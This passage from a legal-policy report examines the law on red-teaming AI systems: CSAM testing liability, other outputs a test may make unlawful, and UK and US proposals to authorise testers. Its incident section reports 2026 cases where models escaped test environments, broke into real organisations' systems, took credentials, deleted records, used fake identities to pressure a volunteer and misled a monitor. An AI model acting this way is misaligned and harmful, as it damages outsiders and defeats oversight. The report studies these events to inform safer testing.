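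The user who generates the image is normally the main offender. A company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher who published the model may be liable for assisting. Their liability depends on their intent and on facts such as the model's purpose, the quality of its content moderation, and whether the service makes it easy to share images.

Someone who deliberately generates CSAM in a test is in the same legal position as a user, because German law considers intent and the tester acts intentionally. The criminal code makes an exception for obtaining or holding such material solely to carry out official or professional duties. An employee assigned to test a model might be able to rely on this exception, but an outsider testing out of curiosity could not.

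German law may also affect what happens after a test. The paper finds that "conditional" intent is enough for liability, which in German law generally means that a person foresaw a crime as possible and accepted the risk. If a developer learns that its model can produce CSAM and releases it unchanged, prosecutors have evidence of such intent, whereas improving the safeguards after a test is evidence against it. Developers face the same dilemma with civil liability, but under criminal law an individual could go to prison.

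### Testing the parts separately

Since testers cannot safely produce the material, many look for indirect evidence that a model could. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests checking whether a model can produce both an ordinary picture of a child and a picture of a nude adult, each of which is generally lawful by itself. If the model can produce both, Thorn assumes it can combine them.

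This check can be wrong in both directions. A model that produces both components may still fail to combine them, or the developer may have added a filter that blocks the combination. The check can't detect that filter, because neither picture alone would trigger it. A developer could therefore improve its safeguards considerably without changing the result.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Some developers try to remove one component of CSAM from the training data by deleting pictures of children. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and an international team studied whether this works, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. In early results that Redmiles described in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), a model could still produce the combination after the team had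 automatically removed about 94% of the training images of one component.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) gives the team's full results. The best of more than 20 automated methods detected 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave 60,000 undetected for every million in the data. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but 12 attempts were still enough to produce it with high probability. The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models whose weights are public.

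These results suggest that a brief component check could pass a model that a persistent user could misuse. Suppose a filtered model produces a recognisable child in one attempt out of five. A tester who tries once will miss this ability 80% of the time, but a user who tries 12 times has a 93% chance of success. Testers can reduce this error with more attempts, but they still have to guess how the separate abilities combine.

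Nobody outside an authorised programme can easily check that guess. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they also change a child's appearance, but they acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model may be better at generating one than the other. They could not test how accurate their substitute was, because generating CSAM is illegal where they work. The Technology Coalition accepts that legal limits reduce what such tests can reveal, but says the tests still give meaningful insight into a system's weaknesses. That seems right for obvious failures, but a good result on a lawful substitute is weak evidence that a model is safe.

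### Working through authorised partners

A company can also rely on an organisation allowed to handle the material. Mithani reports that NCMEC is the only group the federal government has authorised to do so. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that working through partners slows his team down. If one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers cannot examine the relevant images themselves and have to wait for feedback from a partner that can legally store and review them.

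Developers usually improve a system by making a small change, checking the result and trying again. If each round of feedback took a week, 20 rounds would take almost five months. An authorisation to store and review existing material also does not obviously cover generating more, so a partner may be better able to check a detection tool than to attack an image generator.

Rust-Smith said that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on particular models, but holds back because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky" in law. This is unusually direct evidence that legal doubt prevents tests. Thorn specialises in child safety and advertises a red-teaming service for AI companies (Thorn, 2025), so it has the expertise and a commercial reason to do the work. If it is unsure where the legal boundary lies, a small developer or an academic is unlikely to know.

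The Stanford interview study also finds that legal risk is hindering CSAM red teaming at mainstream AI companies. Its 52 interviewees included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims as well as platform staff, so only some could have described this from experience. The study does not show that testing has stopped, and Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, though it did not explain how. Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, have committed to principles that include such testing.

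### How likely a prosecution is

The fear of prosecution is much better documented than actual prosecutions. Mithani's article describes the fear in detail but mentions no case against a good-faith AI tester. Anderegg was not a good-faith tester, since prosecutors accuse him of sending sexual images to a minor. Prosecutors can decline to bring a case, and they would have little to gain from charging a safety team that kept careful records, reported what it found and used the results to fix a model.

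Even a small legal risk may stop a test, though. A conviction for producing an obscene image carries a minimum of five years in prison, and an investigation alone could ruin a tester's career. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research does not help, because it covers only charges under the CFAA. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on this material, but they cannot protect testers from federal charges.

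Developers are also under pressure to stop their products from generating abuse imagery. *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes how, in late 2025, users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children, and it often did so. Regulators around the world began investigating. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, reports that a coalition of attorneys general urged xAI to adopt immediate safeguards. So far, the visible legal pressure has been on companies whose products generate the material, not on people who test for it.

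The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified 8,111 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 154% more than the year before, according to Keoghs' *Child Sexual Abuse Material and AI*. A developer that avoids testing reduces one legal risk but still faces another, and leaves more children exposed to harm.

The legal risk to testers depends heavily on what they do and who they are. A company employee who tests only lawful components, follows a written plan and reports accidental outputs is unlikely to be charged. An employee who deliberately generates the material avoids charges only if prosecutors choose not to bring them. An uninvited researcher who does the same faces the most risk, because the developer may report the account before anyone knows it was a test, and a claim of good faith made after an arrest is hard to tell from an excuse.

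## What else can a test produce or do that breaks the law?

Obtaining harmful answers from an AI system is usually legal. Whether the answers lead to a crime depends on what the tester intends to do with them, whether they keep them, and who else sees them. A test that reaches someone else's computers raises a harder problem, because the owner never agreed to take part. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

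The table leaves out CSAM, which is usually a crime to make whatever the purpose.

| Test result | What can make it unlawful | Main law | Position of a good-faith tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb or other weapon | Intent | US: 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Usually safe, for lack of a criminal purpose |
| Information useful to a terrorist | Possession | UK: Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Needs a reasonable excuse |
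| Nuclear weapons data | Disclosure | US: Atomic Energy Act | Should test only with the government |
| Sensitive military or dual-use technology | Disclosure to a foreign person | US: export controls | May need a licence |
| Sexual image of a real adult | Creation (UK) or publication (US) | UK: Sexual Offences Act 2003; US: Take It Down Act | Can use pictures of adults who consent |
| A real person's private data | Obtaining, keeping or disclosing it | UK and EU data protection law | Needs a lawful reason to hold it |
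| Copyrighted text | Copying | Copyright law | Has a good fair use argument in the US |
| Entry into an outsider's computer | Unauthorised access, or damage to the owner | Computer-misuse laws and negligence | Gets no help from the developer's permission |

### Weapons instructions in the United States

Section 842(p) prohibits teaching anyone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on how to do so. It applies only to someone who intends the information to help with a federal crime of violence, or who gives it to a particular person knowing that that person plans one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

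This law poses little risk to most testers. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb has received information, not distributed it. Sending the answer to the developer is distribution, but the tester does so to get the flaw fixed. Even publishing the answer would not be an offence under this section unless the tester wanted it used in an attack or knew that a recipient planned one. Publication could still help an attacker, so a responsible tester would not publish the answer.

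A written test plan helps show what the tester intended. It would not excuse someone who followed the AI system's instructions to see whether they worked, since other laws control explosives and dangerous pathogens.

### Information useful to terrorists in the United Kingdom

British law is stricter about the same answer. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing a document containing such information online, so a tester who saves nothing may still need a defence.

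The information must be of a kind that calls for an explanation. The House of Lords held in 2009 that a bomb-making manual qualifies, while an ordinary document such as a train timetable does not, even if a terrorist might find it useful. A log of successful jailbreaks about explosives would probably qualify.

It is a defence to have a reasonable excuse. The act gives academic research and journalism as examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so a company's safety tester can argue that commercial testing is also a reasonable excuse. Once the tester produces enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the excuse must be objectively reasonable. In the 2009 case, one defendant said he had collected the material to annoy prison staff, and the Lords did not accept this as an excuse.

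An academic with an approved research plan is in a much stronger legal position than a hobbyist with a folder of bomb recipes and no notes. Either can reduce the risk by recording only whether the model answered and keeping as few full answers as possible.

### Nuclear data and export controls

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers data from any source, so a private person can create Restricted Data without seeing a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

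A model might produce Restricted Data by combining published facts. Disclosing such data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A tester who reports a flaw privately would usually have no reason to believe that, but the limits of the law are uncertain. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeal court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

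Testers without a security clearance cannot tell whether a model's weapon design is accurate, and an expert who confirms that it is may be disclosing a secret. Developers therefore run these tests with the government. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile and whose staff can judge the answers. The agency also gave Anthropic a harm list, a set of warning signs that leaves out the most dangerous details so that staff without clearances can read it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter.

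Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technical information to other countries, even when it is not secret, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A tester in Boston who shares a model's detailed answer about missile guidance with a foreign colleague could need a licence. Public information is generally exempt, but a tester may not know whether a model has repeated something public or produced something new. Government partners can check this too.

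### Images, personal data and copyrighted text

A 2025 law made it an offence in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 prohibits publishing such images, so a private test should not violate it. Testers in both places can avoid most of the risk by using pictures of adults who have agreed in writing, but this would not show whether a model treats celebrities differently.

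If a model outputs a real person's medical history, UK and EU data protection law can make the tester responsible for the copy in the test log. The tester needs a lawful reason to hold it and must keep it secure. In the UK, knowingly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it can also be a crime, though there is a public-interest defence. Testers can often use their own data or invented records instead of other people's information.

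A test for memorised copyrighted text succeeds only by making a copy of it. American testers can argue fair use, and the Register of Copyrights was sympathetic to that argument in 2024. In November 2025 a court in Munich held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple prompts. That reasoning may not protect a tester who needs thousands of elaborate prompts to extract a book.

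### Tests that reached outside organisations

The 2026 incidents happened while developers and evaluators were measuring how well models could hack. In most of these tests the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The testers had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

- OpenAI: In July, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) states that it was running the test internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services.
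- Anthropic: The company found four incidents, the earliest in January. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three it found, which took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. In one, a model reached a company's database and took credentials. In another, malicious code ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later disclosed the fourth and added that one model had deleted records.
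- Meta: One of its models exploited a weakness in another organisation's service during a test by Irregular, as The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has not confirmed a report that the model altered the organisation's internal systems.
- Google: In May, Gemini entered three companies' systems, also during a test by Irregular. Google said this caused no damage and that it had informed the companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

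A government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had a similar incident in July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

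AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Irregular's environments were connected by mistake and OpenAI's models found a way online themselves.

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, which dated back as far as April. A company can't claim compensation for an intrusion it doesn't know about, so its rights depend partly on whether the tester is willing to tell it.

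### Legal consequences so far

Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September. The main legal obstacle is intent, because the CFAA applies only if someone accesses a computer knowingly or intentionally, and there is no sign that any company told its models to enter a real one. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company behind it.

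Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does punish reckless damage, but only if it results from intentional access without authorisation. Proving that a company was careless about isolating its agents would therefore not be enough.

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the claim rests on California's computer crime law. The group also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely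 without merit".

The January law removes one defence, but the group must still prove the rest of its claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The group alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own records of earlier warning signs could become evidence of that knowledge, which is how developers fear test results will be used. The computer crime law also gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, so a non-profit may struggle to bring the claim unless it suffered a loss of its own. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

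Australia's government raised the possibility of a police referral after an OpenAI agent obtained files from a Medicare statistics website. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing health research, not taking a hacking test. It is uncertain whether the agent broke in, because the website's own code may have directed visitors to the files, according to Martin's *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026).

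Other consequences have been political. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation, and Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter to Meta questioning how the company had authorised weaker safeguards for its test. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

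### Who answers when an outside evaluator runs the test?

Both the evaluator and the developer would probably be liable to a victim if each was careless. No court appears to have decided this for an AI test, but the Anthropic incidents show how a victim could argue it.

The case against Irregular is that it ran an environment with an open internet connection and chose a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. The case against Anthropic is that it supplied a model without the usual safeguards, wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and did not monitor the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on testing procedures. Anthropic said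 it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about engineering and does not amount to an admission of liability.

Anthropic later changed its explanation in a way that could matter in court. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. One model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. That behaviour is evidence against the company that trained the model, whereas a bad network setting is mainly evidence against whoever was responsible for the network. Google did not consider its incidents misalignment, and said its model stopped when it realised the companies were real.

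California's January law could apply to both the developer, who "developed" the model, and the evaluator, who "uses" it. Neither could then blame the model alone, but each could still blame the other.

However, a victim may have trouble recovering any compensation. Computer-misuse claims usually require knowledge or intent. Negligence claims do not, but courts in the United States and England are often reluctant to award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating an intrusion. Later victims will find it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable, because developers can no longer call such an incident "unprecedented", as OpenAI did in July 2026.

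How the law divides responsibility can matter as much as who was at fault. Suppose an intrusion costs a company $10 million, and a court finds the evaluator 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The evaluator has $2 million of insurance and no other assets. If each must pay only its own share, the victim gets $4 million from the developer and $2 million from the evaluator, and loses the other $4 million. If the law lets the victim claim the whole amount from either, as it generally does in England and, for economic losses, in California, the victim can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer can then claim $6 million from the evaluator, but will recover only $2 million.

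### Contracts, insurance and isolation

A developer's permission cannot protect a tester from lawsuits by outsiders, because the right to sue belongs to whoever owns the affected system. The developers let AISI switch off their models' hacking filters, but AISI's agents still broke the terms of service of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Legislation could bar such claims, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed the liability exemption that he said AI developers were asking for.

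The developer and evaluator can settle by contract how they share the cost. They can specify who checks the network, who watches each run, who tells the victims, and who pays them. They can also include an indemnity, though it is worth only as much as the company giving it can pay. In the $10 million example, a promise by the evaluator to cover everything would have saved the developer only $2 million. A small evaluator therefore has good reason to ask for an indemnity from the developer, which can afford it.

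Insurance can pay what an evaluator cannot, but policies commonly exclude deliberate or criminal acts. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. An evaluator should get written confirmation that its policy covers harm caused by autonomous agents that leave a test environment.

Isolation is more useful than either, since it can prevent the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards:

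- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation begins.
- Ask the model to try to escape the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for other routes.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
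- Monitor every run as it happens, and stop any that goes beyond its scope.

Checking the connection beforehand matters because these failures can be rare. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs had reached outsiders, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading a few hundred transcripts would probably have missed them, but a simple network check should have revealed the open connection.

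None of these measures gives complete protection. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Some tests need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic says that before such tests it will work out with the evaluator whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

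The list may also have a legal effect that Anthropic did not intend. If an evaluator ignores the list and an agent harms someone outside the test, the victim can cite the list as evidence of what a careful tester would have done.

### Proposed laws and the UK measures of October 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, report certain incidents and preserve forensic records. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The summary mentions no compensation for victims, and the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would exclude most independent evaluators. Nextgov's *Lawmakers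 introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* describes an earlier bill that would also require developers to report safety incidents.

The measures the UK announced on 12 October do not change who is liable when a test harms an outsider. They create no defence for testers and no new claim for victims. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

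A reporting duty could still help victims indirectly by making them aware of an intrusion. Its value would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident, as Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks points out in Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). If it covered only developers and essential services, an independent evaluator might not have to report an intrusion. For now, a British company whose systems an agent enters during a test has to seek compensation under other law, such as negligence, because the Computer Misuse Act doesn't allow civil claims.

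## How can a statute permit tests that would otherwise be crimes?

A legislature can give testers a defence to the crimes a test would otherwise involve, and can limit it to those with official approval. The UK Parliament took this approach in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives a minister the power to create the defence through regulations. The government does not appear to have made any regulations by early December, so British testers probably still have no new protection. The United States has no federal equivalent.

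### How the UK defence would work

The power belongs to the Secretary of State, which legally means any senior minister. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary as the ministers who will choose testers. The process has four steps:

1. The minister drafts regulations that set out the defence, and consults the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their control.
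2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The minister authorises particular testers and sets conditions.
4. If prosecutors charge an authorised tester with one of the listed offences, the tester can use the defence.

Section 111 covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" a test that has one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as when offenders retrain an image generator on abuse images. The second is to check whether a technology can create such material, so the section also covers tests of ordinary image generators and chatbots.

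The words "in connection with" probably cover storing an image or sending it to the developer. An earlier version of the power explicitly mentioned keeping information, but section 111 does not, so the regulations should make this clear. They also need to specify whether testers must prove the defence or prosecutors must disprove it, because section 111 does not.

The regulations can let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They can also create offences for breaking a condition, but only offences punishable with a fine.

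"Prohibited material" means anything that could give rise to a "relevant offence", so the scope of the defence depends on the list of offences in section 112. The table groups the offences for England and Wales.

| Subject | Relevant offences |
|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images; possessing prohibited non-photographic images |
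| Tools and instructions for abuse | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images; possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating a fake one without consent, asking someone to create one, or sharing a real or fake one |
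| Obscenity in general | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

Because the list includes distribution, the regulations could let a tester send a harmful output to the developer as proof of a flaw. American testers cannot safely do this with CSAM. The list also covers more than images. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had widened the power so that testers could check whether a model gives advice on grooming.

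Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Northern Ireland's list has no offence about intimate images of adults, and Scotland's covers disclosing such images but not creating them.

### Offences missing from the list

The same Act created an offence of making or supplying a tool for producing fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence has been in force since 29 June, but section 112 does not list it. A tester might commit it by retraining a model to see how easily it will undress people in photographs. The tester could argue that the purpose was to prevent crime, but would have to prove that in court.

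Section 112 also omits two new offences covering pornography that shows sex between relatives or someone pretending to be under 16. A test for extreme pornography could accidentally produce either kind of image. This gap is less serious because a person can defend a possession charge by proving a legitimate reason for having the image. Neither offence was in force in late August 2026.

The minister can add offences to the list through further regulations, again with the approval of both Houses. Until then an authorised tester has to plan each test around the list. For example, a researcher approved to test for child abuse images is not protected when testing for bomb-making instructions, because the Terrorism Act is not on the list.

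The Computer Misuse Act is not on the list either. The defence would not waive a developer's terms of service, so a charity that tested a closed model without the developer's agreement could still lose its account.

### Why the government chose named testers

The government first proposed a narrower power that covered only tools for generating child abuse images and required the regulations themselves to specify any outside tester. Under the enacted version, Parliament approves the rules, and the minister then chooses testers without a vote.

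The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) gives practical reasons for this. The testers will change over time, and a delay in approving a new tester could leave a dangerous tool untested. The conditions are likely to be technical, and AI changes too quickly for Parliament to write them into an Act. The Home Office also wanted a way to punish a tester who seriously broke the safety conditions, which is easier if it knows who the testers are.

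These are good reasons to keep the technical rules out of the Act, but weaker reasons to leave out basic rules on fairness. The memorandum describes choosing testers as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process", but the process determines who may do something that could otherwise lead to ten years in prison. Section 111 does not require the minister to publish the testers' names, the criteria for approval or the reasons for a refusal.

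Few members of the House of Lords objected to authorisation itself. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" when he introduced the defence on 27 November 2025, and that Lord Davies of Gower, for the opposition, supported it as long as its users "remain strictly authorised by the Secretary of State".

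Parliament used other kinds of exemption elsewhere in the Act. Under section 72, which was not yet in force in late August, making or possessing a generator of child abuse images will carry up to five years in prison. Anyone charged has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Intelligence officers have a defence for work that serves their agency's functions, and people working for Ofcom, the communications regulator, have one for their work on online safety.

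A defence based on purpose is open to everyone, including the government's critics, but testers find out whether it protects them only at trial. A defence based on a person's job gives more certainty to a small group of officials. Authorisation can give outsiders that certainty and lets the government inspect their work, although it also lets the government decide which of its critics may test. Authorisation is probably the best of these for tests designed to produce CSAM, because the material is harmful enough to justify checking people before they start. A defence based on purpose would still help someone who accidentally produces an illegal image during an ordinary test.

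### Test limits, storage and deletion

The Act contains no rules on how to run a test. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the institute and the Home Office will consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics about such rules. The safeguards are meant to prevent leaks, set limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing.

A limit on the number of attempts could make a test useless. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such image, and will produce three on average. If the conditions allow only 500 attempts, the chance falls to 39%.

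A limit on illegal images would work better. The tester could make up to 3,000 attempts but would have to stop at the first confirmed illegal image. A safe model could complete the test without producing any, while an unsafe one would usually fail early. Stopping at the first image gives only a rough estimate of how often the model fails, but that is often enough to show that the developer needs to fix it.

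The images should stay on an encrypted computer with no internet connection, and the tester should record who opens them. Testers usually need to keep an image only until someone has confirmed the result. The developer may not need the image, since a description, the prompt and the failure rate could be enough to reproduce the problem.

Many image generators start from a random number called a seed. Even after testers delete an image, someone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can often recreate it exactly. A test log that records these details therefore needs as much protection as the images.

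Possessing the log may also become illegal. Section 75, which was not in force in late August, extends the offence of possessing a paedophile manual to guidance on creating child abuse images. That offence is on the section 112 list, so the regulations can protect an authorised tester who keeps a log, but they would not automatically protect an engineer at another company who receives a copy.

The regulations also need to cover testers who lose their authorisation. If the defence ended immediately, a tester with stored images could be committing an offence by possessing them. A short period for destroying the material or handing it to the police would avoid this.

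A tester who breaches the rules by deleting a file two days late should not lose the whole defence and face a charge of making the image. A fine is enough for that mistake, but it would be far too lenient for an employee who took images home for personal use. The Act already separates these cases to some extent, because copying an image for personal use is not part of a test and would fall outside the defence.

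### Testers' wellbeing

People who review abuse images for long periods can suffer lasting distress, so the conditions should limit how much anyone has to see. Software can sort the outputs first. If it flags 30 of 3,000 images, a reviewer can look at those 30, starting with small, blurred, black-and-white versions. A reviewer should also check a sample of the rest, because the software will miss some illegal images.

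Employers can limit reviewers' hours on this work, pay for counselling, and let staff leave the project without harm to their careers. These protections cost money, which is one reason to approve organisations with experience of the material. The government named the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts already review abuse images, as a likely tester.

### Options in the United States

Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on this material. The exemption has limited practical value because it does not protect testers from federal charges. It is more useful as a precedent for legislators elsewhere.

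Pfefferkorn proposes a federal law that would permit tests that would otherwise be crimes. Congress could protect testers from federal charges and expressly override state laws that would still punish them. It could also exempt a developer's approved tests from the duty to report, and no other option could do all three.

The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute tests that meet certain conditions. It took a similar approach to security research in 2022. But a later attorney general could withdraw the letter, and federal law sets no deadline for bringing charges under Section 2252A, so a test in 2027 could lead to a prosecution in 2040. The tester could argue that it was unfair to punish someone who had relied on an official promise, and courts sometimes accept that argument.

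The president could use an executive order to direct prosecutors not to bring these cases and to put an agency in charge of supervising tests. But an executive order cannot change a criminal statute, and a new president can revoke the order on the first day in office, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI.

Prosecutors could also make a private agreement with one company. American courts generally hold the government to such an agreement if the company has done what it promised, so it could be more reliable than a published letter. But it may bind only the prosecutors' office that signed it, and the public might never learn its terms. Large developers with experienced lawyers would be most likely to get one.

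OpenAI has called for a safe harbour for good-faith testing. A safe harbour based on conduct alone could protect academics and small non-profits as well as developers. Like other defences based on purpose, it would leave testers unsure whether they were protected, but Congress could reduce that uncertainty by requiring them to register and submit a plan before they start.

The table rates each option. The ratings for measures that do not yet exist assume that the government drafts them competently.

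| Option | Who is covered | Durability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK authorisation | Testers whom a minister approves | Strong once regulations exist, though the minister can withdraw an approval | Potentially strong, through conditions and penalties |
| Arkansas exemption | Testers facing charges under Arkansas law | Strong against state charges; none against federal ones | No federal supervision |
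| Federal statute | Whoever Congress chooses | Strong; only Congress or the courts could remove it | As strong as Congress makes it |
| Justice Department letter | Anyone who meets its terms | Weak | Moderate at best, since the department may not inspect tests |
| Executive order | Anyone who meets its terms | Weak | Moderate if an agency supervises tests |
| Private agreement | The company that signs | Moderate | Varies, and may be secret |
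| Good-faith safe harbour | Potentially any careful tester | Strong if Congress enacts it | Weak unless testers must register |

The letter, the order and the private agreement also fail to bind state prosecutors. A federal statute is therefore the best long-term solution, and a Justice Department letter is the most realistic temporary one.

As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would not authorise CSAM tests.

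The lack of an American exemption also weakens the British one. Many leading closed models run on servers in the United States. If an authorised tester in London made one produce CSAM, the image might exist on an American server before it reached Britain. The developer might have to report it, and British regulations would not bind American prosecutors. Authorised testers may therefore have to use copies of models that run entirely in the UK.

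### Offenders who pose as testers

An offender caught with illegal images could claim to be a tester. Under the UK scheme, this excuse would fail unless the person already had an authorisation that covered the work. The police could check the authorisation's date and compare the images with the test plan.

An offender who works for an authorised organisation is a more serious risk. The Act allows the minister to authorise "persons", which in law can include companies, so the regulations need to specify which employees may take part. The minister could require background checks, a list of named staff, and two people to be present whenever someone opens the material. These measures would make abuse harder to hide, though they would not stop every dishonest employee.

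### Leaks

A leak would be harmful even if the test produced only a few images, particularly if they showed a real child. The number is still likely to be small compared with what offenders already produce. AISI cites an Internet Watch Foundation report that found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on a single dark-web forum in one month.

A leaked method could do more damage than the images a test produces. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards would let other people produce as many images as they wanted until the developer fixed the flaw. A leaked model that testers had retrained to produce abuse images would be worse, because nobody could fix the copies. The minister could allow retraining only when a test with ordinary prompts would not answer the question, and require the tester to destroy the altered model afterwards.

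### Small and critical groups

AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". A short list is easier to supervise, but it favours large developers and established charities. Fees could exclude more organisations. If the scheme cost £1 million a year and ten testers shared the cost equally, each would pay £100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but a university research group probably could not.

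A minister might also hesitate to approve a group that had criticised the government or an important AI company. A rejected group could ask a court to review the decision, but that is slow and expensive. The regulations could reduce the problem by requiring published criteria, a deadline for decisions, reasons for refusals and an independent appeal. The government could also waive fees for non-profits.

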